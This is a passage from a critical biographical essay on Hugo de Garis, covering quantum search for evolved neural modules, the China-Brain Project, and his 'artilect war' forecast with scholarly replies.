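(1/√2ᴺ) Σ |x⟩|f(x)⟩

A measurement returns only one chromosome with its fitness, and each chromosome has the same probability, 1/2ᴺ, so an ordinary computer can do as well by picking a chromosome at random and testing it.

To find a good chromosome, the quantum computer must first raise that chromosome's amplitude. Lov Grover published the standard method in 1996. Suppose one of four candidates is good, and each starts with an amplitude of 1/2. The computer flips the sign of the good candidate's amplitude, making it −1/2, so the average amplitude falls to (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2) ÷ 4 = 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about this average, replacing each amplitude a with 2 × 1/4 − a. The amplitudes of the three bad candidates become 0 and that of the good one becomes 1,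 so a measurement is certain to find it.

With more candidates, the computer has to repeat these operations. If one chromosome among 2ᴺ is good, Grover's method takes about (π/4)√2ᴺ steps. This is a quadratic speed-up, and computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm that relies only on testing candidates can do substantially better.

For the illustrative 12-neuron network, which has a 1,152-bit chromosome, Grover's method would still take about 10¹⁷³ steps, compared with 10³⁴⁷ tests for a classical search. A short run on the CBM evaluated 10,000 chromosomes. In 10,000 steps, Grover's method could search all chromosomes of about 27 bits, enough for three 8-bit weights.

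A genetic algorithm can succeed with so few tests because similar chromosomes often have similar scores, so finding a good one helps locate better ones. Quantum algorithms might use this similarity too, but they would have to combine quantum search with evolution. Johannsen, Kurur and Lengler (2010) did this in *Can Quantum Search Accelerate Evolutionary Algorithms?*, where they defined quantum versions of simple evolutionary algorithms that keep a single candidate and never replace it with a worse one.

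Some researchers have explored a more radical way around the readout problem. De Oliveira (2017), in *Neural Networks Architecture Evaluation in a Quantum Computer*, cites earlier work that used a "nonlinear quantum operator" to select a network's architecture. In theory, certain nonlinear operations could quickly find a rare good candidate. But standard quantum mechanics is linear, and no experiment has found an exception.

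De Garis also had no quantum computer on which to test his prediction. *Finding Solutions to NP Problems* compared quantum and evolutionary search more cautiously and, because a direct test was impossible, left readers to judge which was more promising. De Garis acknowledged that his opinions were "still evolving". However, his claim fails mathematically, so it would be wrong even with better hardware.

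### Cheaper brains

His group soon returned to evolution, with much cheaper equipment. *MULTI-MOD* (De Garis and Batty, 2004) presented PC software for controlling a brain of 10,000 evolved modules. *Building a cheaper artificial brain* (De Garis, Ce and Batty, 2005) described a way to evolve the modules that reduced the cost from $500,000 to about $3,000. The group used a commercial board from Celoxica with a single Xilinx chip of three million logic gates. They wrote both the neural model and the genetic algorithm in a high-level programming language, so they could change either one without commissioning new hardware. De Garis also published his book *The Artilect War* in 2005.

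By a rough calculation, a PC could now run the finished brain. If each module were the 144-weight network in the earlier example, 10,000 modules would need 1.44 million multiplications per time step. A 2004 PC could do hundreds of millions a second, enough for a hundred or more time steps each second. The fast chip was still useful for evolving the modules.

Under the new arrangement, de Garis no longer depended on Korkin or on a chip that Xilinx had stopped making, but deciding what 10,000 modules should do and how to connect them was no easier. In June 2006, by then at Wuhan University, he was still arguing that building such a brain at low cost was technologically possible.

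## The China-Brain Project, the books and retirement

De Garis's link with Wuhan University began during his years in Japan. He was an adjunct professor at the university by early 2000, when Times Higher Education published his article on the robot kitten. According to *Hugo de Garis*, an entry in a transhumanist wiki, he became a professor at Wuhan's international school of software in May 2006. He taught topological quantum computing, a proposed way of protecting qubits from noise, and expected it to revolutionise computer science.

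By 2008 he had moved to Xiamen University in Fujian province. That year he received 3 million RMB (about $436,000) over four years to build "China's first artificial brain". The wiki entry assigns this grant to his group at Wuhan, but his own papers point to Xiamen. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, de Garis called himself director of the China-Brain Project and gave a Xiamen address. The project's first progress report also came from Xiamen. He may have won the grant while still in Wuhan, but he ran the project from Xiamen.

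### A cheap brain becomes a larger project

The first plan followed from the low-cost work in Utah. De Garis wanted about 15,000 modules to control hundreds of robot behaviours. He estimated that the equipment would cost $3,000: $1,500 for an FPGA board, $1,000 for the robot and $500 for a PC. The board was supposed to evolve modules 50 times faster than a PC alone. He hoped that the low price would lead other groups around the world to copy him. The equipment came to less than 1% of the grant, so most of the money presumably paid for people.

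The plan had grown by October 2008, when *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, reported on the first six months. The budget was now 10.5 million RMB, with support from the province, and the target was 10,000 to 50,000 modules by the end of 2011. About 20 people were involved, eight of them professors. Zhou Changle, dean of the School of Information Science and Technology, was responsible for a "consciousness" team that was to give the robot some self-awareness. He liked to call the whole project the "Conscious Robot Project", although his team had not yet decided what it would do. Shi Xiaodong and Ben Goertzel led the work on language, and other teams worked on vision, the robot, the FPGA boards and a small supercomputer. Jiang Min, Pan Wei, Miao Kehua and Lian Ruiting were among the paper's other co-authors.

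De Garis wanted the Chinese government to set up a "Chinese Artificial Brain Administration" within five to ten years. It would be modelled on NASA, employ thousands of scientists and engineers, and aim to dominate an industry that he expected to be the world's largest by about 2030.

### Evolving, downloading and connecting

Special hardware would evolve the modules one at a time. The group would download each finished module into a PC or supercomputer, and human "brain architects" would then decide how to connect the modules.

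The group needed a new neural model because it wanted modules that could process photographs. Its images measured 60 × 60 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a module needed 60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 input neurons. A fully connected network of that many neurons, the kind de Garis had used for LIZZY, would have 10,800 × 10,800, or about 117 million, connections.

The new model was called Parcone, for "partially connected neural evolutionary". Each neuron had a list of the neurons it connected to, with a weight for each connection. The program stored the list as a hash table, so it could look up an entry by the neuron's ID number without searching the whole list. Mutation flipped bits in the weights and added or cut connections at random. Evolution could therefore adjust both the weights, as in LIZZY, and the wiring, as in CoDi-1Bit.

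For the first test, the group took five photographs of each of six people from different angles. They evolved a module to give a strong positive output for three pictures of one person and a strong negative output for three pictures each of two others. The module also gave a strong positive output for the two pictures of the first person that had not been used to evolve it, and the group concluded that it "generalized well".

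That reading is generous, because a network with 10,800 inputs can fit nine training pictures in many ways, some of which have little to do with faces. If the person had darker hair or stood in front of a lighter wall, a module could respond to that and still get the remaining pictures right. A harder test would have used new photographs taken elsewhere and included the three people the module had never seen, but the group reported no such test.

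They then evolved detectors for shoes, mobile phones and other objects. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes about as often. That is respectable for one module, but in a brain with 1,000 detectors, a 5% error rate would mean about 50 false alarms for every object the robot looked at.

The errors also matter for the report's most interesting idea, that the robot could learn continuously. If all its existing detectors gave a negative output, the brain would treat the object as new, evolve a detector for it in about a second and store it. But if 100 detectors each reject an unfamiliar object 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The robot would almost never identify an object as new. Real detectors would share some of their errors, and the group could have set a stricter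 threshold, so the true figure might be higher, but continuous learning would still have needed far more accurate modules.

The group planned a program called IMSI (Inter Module Signaling Interface) to connect the modules. An architect would specify each connection, for example from the output of module 2849 to the second input of module 9361. IMSI would store these connections in tables and, like the CBM, run the modules one after another, 25 times a second.

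The group tested the speed with dummy modules of about 1,000 connections each and found that a PC could run tens of thousands of them. Running 10,000 modules 25 times a second means computing 250 million connections a second. A face detector that used every pixel value would need at least 10,800 connections, so a brain made of such modules would run at less than a tenth of the speed. The group's cluster of 10 to 20 PCs could probably have handled that load.

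### The robot

The robot was now a NAO, a two-legged model from the French company Aldebaran. It was 58 cm tall, had 25 motors and cost about $20,000, nearly seven times the original plan's whole equipment budget. Aldebaran supplied it with software called Choregraphe for programming its movements. De Garis and his colleagues had intended to evolve the motion control but dropped the idea when they saw how well Choregraphe worked.

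This decision was sensible but also a significant retreat, because de Garis's first success with evolved networks had been a pair of walking legs, and he was now buying the ability to walk from a manufacturer. However, he no longer had to supply an exact target curve for every movement. He would instead evolve the pattern detectors and the modules that chose between behaviours based on signals from outside and from the robot itself, such as boredom or "hunger" (a low battery).

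The group would count the robot as a success if a casual observer felt that it "has a brain behind it". They admitted that nobody would see the brain itself, and that they hoped to impress people enough to keep their funding. But an ordinary program that picked from hundreds of well-made movements might impress the same observer, so a convincing demonstration would not have shown that evolved modules were a good way to build a brain.

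### What existed when he retired

In October 2008 the Parcone program and a few detectors were working, and the group was testing modules to detect motion. It had not yet put Parcone on its three FPGA boards, and it planned to write IMSI that November. It needed to do both before it could build a "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules. The group planned to build brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules in the second year and to reach a total of tens of thousands of modules in the last two years. Going from 100 modules to even 10,000 in two years would have meant adding about 14 a day. Fast hardware could easily evolve that many, but people still had to choose the training examples for each module and work out where it belonged.

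Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to check de Garis's stories about the country's potential. His blog post *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009) describes a summer school at the Artificial Brain Lab on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. The school's practical week used OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI system, rather than Parcone. Goertzel also demonstrated the lab's robot to university officials.

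He came away thinking de Garis was "probably right" that AGI research could advance faster in China than elsewhere, provided that enough foreign experts came. Chinese students were strong in mathematics, and the country had never had an "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith in AI. But salaries were low by international standards, and he found little experience of managing complex software projects, a particular problem for a project that had to coordinate six teams and thousands of modules.

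The last substantial account of the project is a book chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*. By then the group was evolving modules in a few seconds each on a "Tesla", a PC containing Nvidia graphics processors. These chips perform many simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks, and are much easier to program than FPGAs. The chapter describes the 250-square-metre lab and its robot in the present tense, but describes the thousands of detectors as something the brain "will eventually contain".

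De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end. His Atlantykron biography says he assembled evolved modules into China's first artificial brain. That may be true of a small prototype, but there is no published evidence that he built the brain he had promised, with tens of thousands of modules. The introduction to the interview in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) says only that he "was building" it.

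Research at Xiamen continued without him. The introduction to a June 2011 interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, lists Goertzel as a research professor at the university's Fujian Key Lab for Brain-Like Intelligent Systems. The national China Brain Project, a separate programme, covers neuroscience, brain disorders and brain-inspired AI (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2018).

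### Three books, one apparently unpublished

*The Artilect War* (2005) made de Garis known outside his field. In *Multis and Monos* (2010), he argues that people who have lived in several cultures can teach those who know only one, and that this would help bring about a global state.

*Artificial Brains* was to be a 400-page account of the evolved-module approach. World Scientific announced it for November 2010, but in June 2012 Danaylov reported that de Garis was still writing it. One bookseller's page dates the book 30 June 2022, while another World Scientific listing gives 30 August 2027 and marks it as not for sale. The blurb still describes the book as explaining how the author "is building" China's first artificial brain. The book very probably never came out.

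### The artilect warning

De Garis warned about superintelligent machines from the start of his work on evolved networks. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine* in June 1989, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He expected politics would then revolve around which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". He wrote a companion essay on the moral dilemmas, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), in May 1989.

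*Wired* brought him a much larger audience in 1997 with two articles, "The Architect of Man's Demise" in August and "The Brain Builder" in December. A 1999 mailing-list post, *Artilects & stuff*, quotes him as calling a war that would kill billions "almost inevitable" before the end of the 21st century. He had a second draft of the book by 2001, when he was at Utah State.

De Garis summarised the argument in his 2008 conference paper, beginning with hardware. He extrapolated Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to one bit per atom by about 2020. A handheld object would then store about 10²⁴ bits, and if each could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), it could process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. He estimated the human brain's speed at 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. The handheld machine would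 therefore be 10²⁴ times as fast as the brain, and one the size of an asteroid would be 10³⁶ times as fast.

The date was wrong, since commercial memory still needs far more than one atom per bit. More importantly, these figures are processing rates, and de Garis acknowledged that supercomputers close to the brain's rate were "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge once molecular-scale tools could show how the brain works.

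As household robots became cleverer each year, he predicted, people would divide into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. To them, humans are a stepping stone to a higher form of being, and creating it is something like a religion for scientists. They also have commercial and military competition on their side, because neither China nor the United States could let the other get ahead.
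- **Terrans** want to prevent artilects from being built, because such machines might come to regard humans as pests and exterminate them.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. They hope to avoid the conflict this way, but to Terrans an advanced cyborg is as alien as an artilect, so their presence brings the war closer.

One Terran argument comes from de Garis's own method. He expected engineers to evolve artilects, because a brain with a quadrillion connections is too complex to design. Nobody could then predict how the artilects would behave. In Kyoto he had accepted evolved black boxes as a reasonable trade-off for good engineering, but that unpredictability could be fatal in a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

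In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans have to strike first because it will be too late to resist artilects once they exist. They would rather kill millions of Cosmists than risk the lives of billions of people. De Garis imagined assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, followed by a Terran coup against a world government. The Cosmists would have foreseen the attack and armed themselves in advance.

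He estimated the deaths by extending a graph of major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If the last figure is taken as 75 million, deaths rose 75-fold in about 130 years. Another 75-fold rise would give 5.6 billion around 2070, which matches his "gigadeath". But the trend rests on three hand-picked wars, and no war since 1945 has come near the Second World War's toll. Even if the trend were sound, it would only indicate how deadly a great war might be, not whether people would fight one over artilects.

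His main evidence for that was a vote he held after his talks. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and audiences usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk on artilects are not a random sample. Voting no also doesn't show that someone would kill over the issue, especially since most of his listeners, by his own account, were torn. De Garis wavered about the forecast too. In the same paper he wrote that the war "will" kill billions, that it "is likely", and that the dispute "may" lead to it.

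### His own side, and the replies

De Garis puts himself among the Cosmists, although he has also described himself as "highly ambivalent". In *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel called him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for trying to build what he was warning against. De Garis replied that he felt "part of the problem" and had a moral obligation to alert the public because he was helping to pioneer brain building.

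The reply explains why he spoke out, but not why he kept building. His Cosmism explains that better, because he thought artilects might be worth the risk. He could also have pointed out that his modules were nowhere near dangerous. At Starlab he had said that "real AI" was many decades away.

Goertzel found the forecast much less convincing than the engineering. He doubted that there would be another world war, and thought that if one came, it would be about religion, money or national pride. But he accepted that the conflict between AI's supporters and opponents was real and would be a large part of public debate. De Garis has said that he and Goertzel have essentially the same vision of humanity's destiny but differ over whether the transition can be peaceful.

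In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Geraci (2010) placed de Garis's book in a genre he calls "Apocalyptic AI", whose main authors are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the modern version, evolution replaces God, the limits of the human body replace evil, and people live forever as software. Geraci cites de Garis for the ideas that the rise of superintelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics and that it is morally good.

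The parallel fits the Cosmists well, and de Garis openly called their creed a religion. It fits his overall forecast less well because he does not promise that anyone will be saved. Billions of people may die before the artilects exist, and the artilects might then exterminate humanity or leave the planet. Geraci leaves open whether such predictions are accurate. He is concerned that religious hopes influence how the public sees robotics and which research gets funded, so he thinks these hopes should be open to debate.

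### After 2010

Danaylov compares the free mathematics and physics lectures that de Garis puts on YouTube to a graduate-level Khan Academy. In 2012 de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film about "species dominance" and expected the issue to be mainstream by 2014.

He returned to it in a 90-minute interview, apparently with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The Lifeboat Foundation summarised the interview in *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (June 2026). De Garis is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. He doubts that humans can guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves, and he is still torn between admiring what such machines could become and fearing what they might do.

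Each of the systems that impress him is one very large network, trained by gradient descent rather than assembled from evolved modules. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together. A genetic algorithm gets only a single score from each trial, which is very little information for setting billions of weights. Evolution remains useful for other kinds of search. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the candidates are computer programs and a language model proposes the mutations. Researchers have also returned to cellular automata, usually with gradient descent in place of evolution. In a neural cellular automaton, a small network is the rule that every cell follows. Researchers at Google trained one in 2020 to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell, and in 2025 a Google team built a version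 from logic gates, with cells that hold only bits, much as in CoDi-1Bit. These automata are small research models and don't compete with the large networks.
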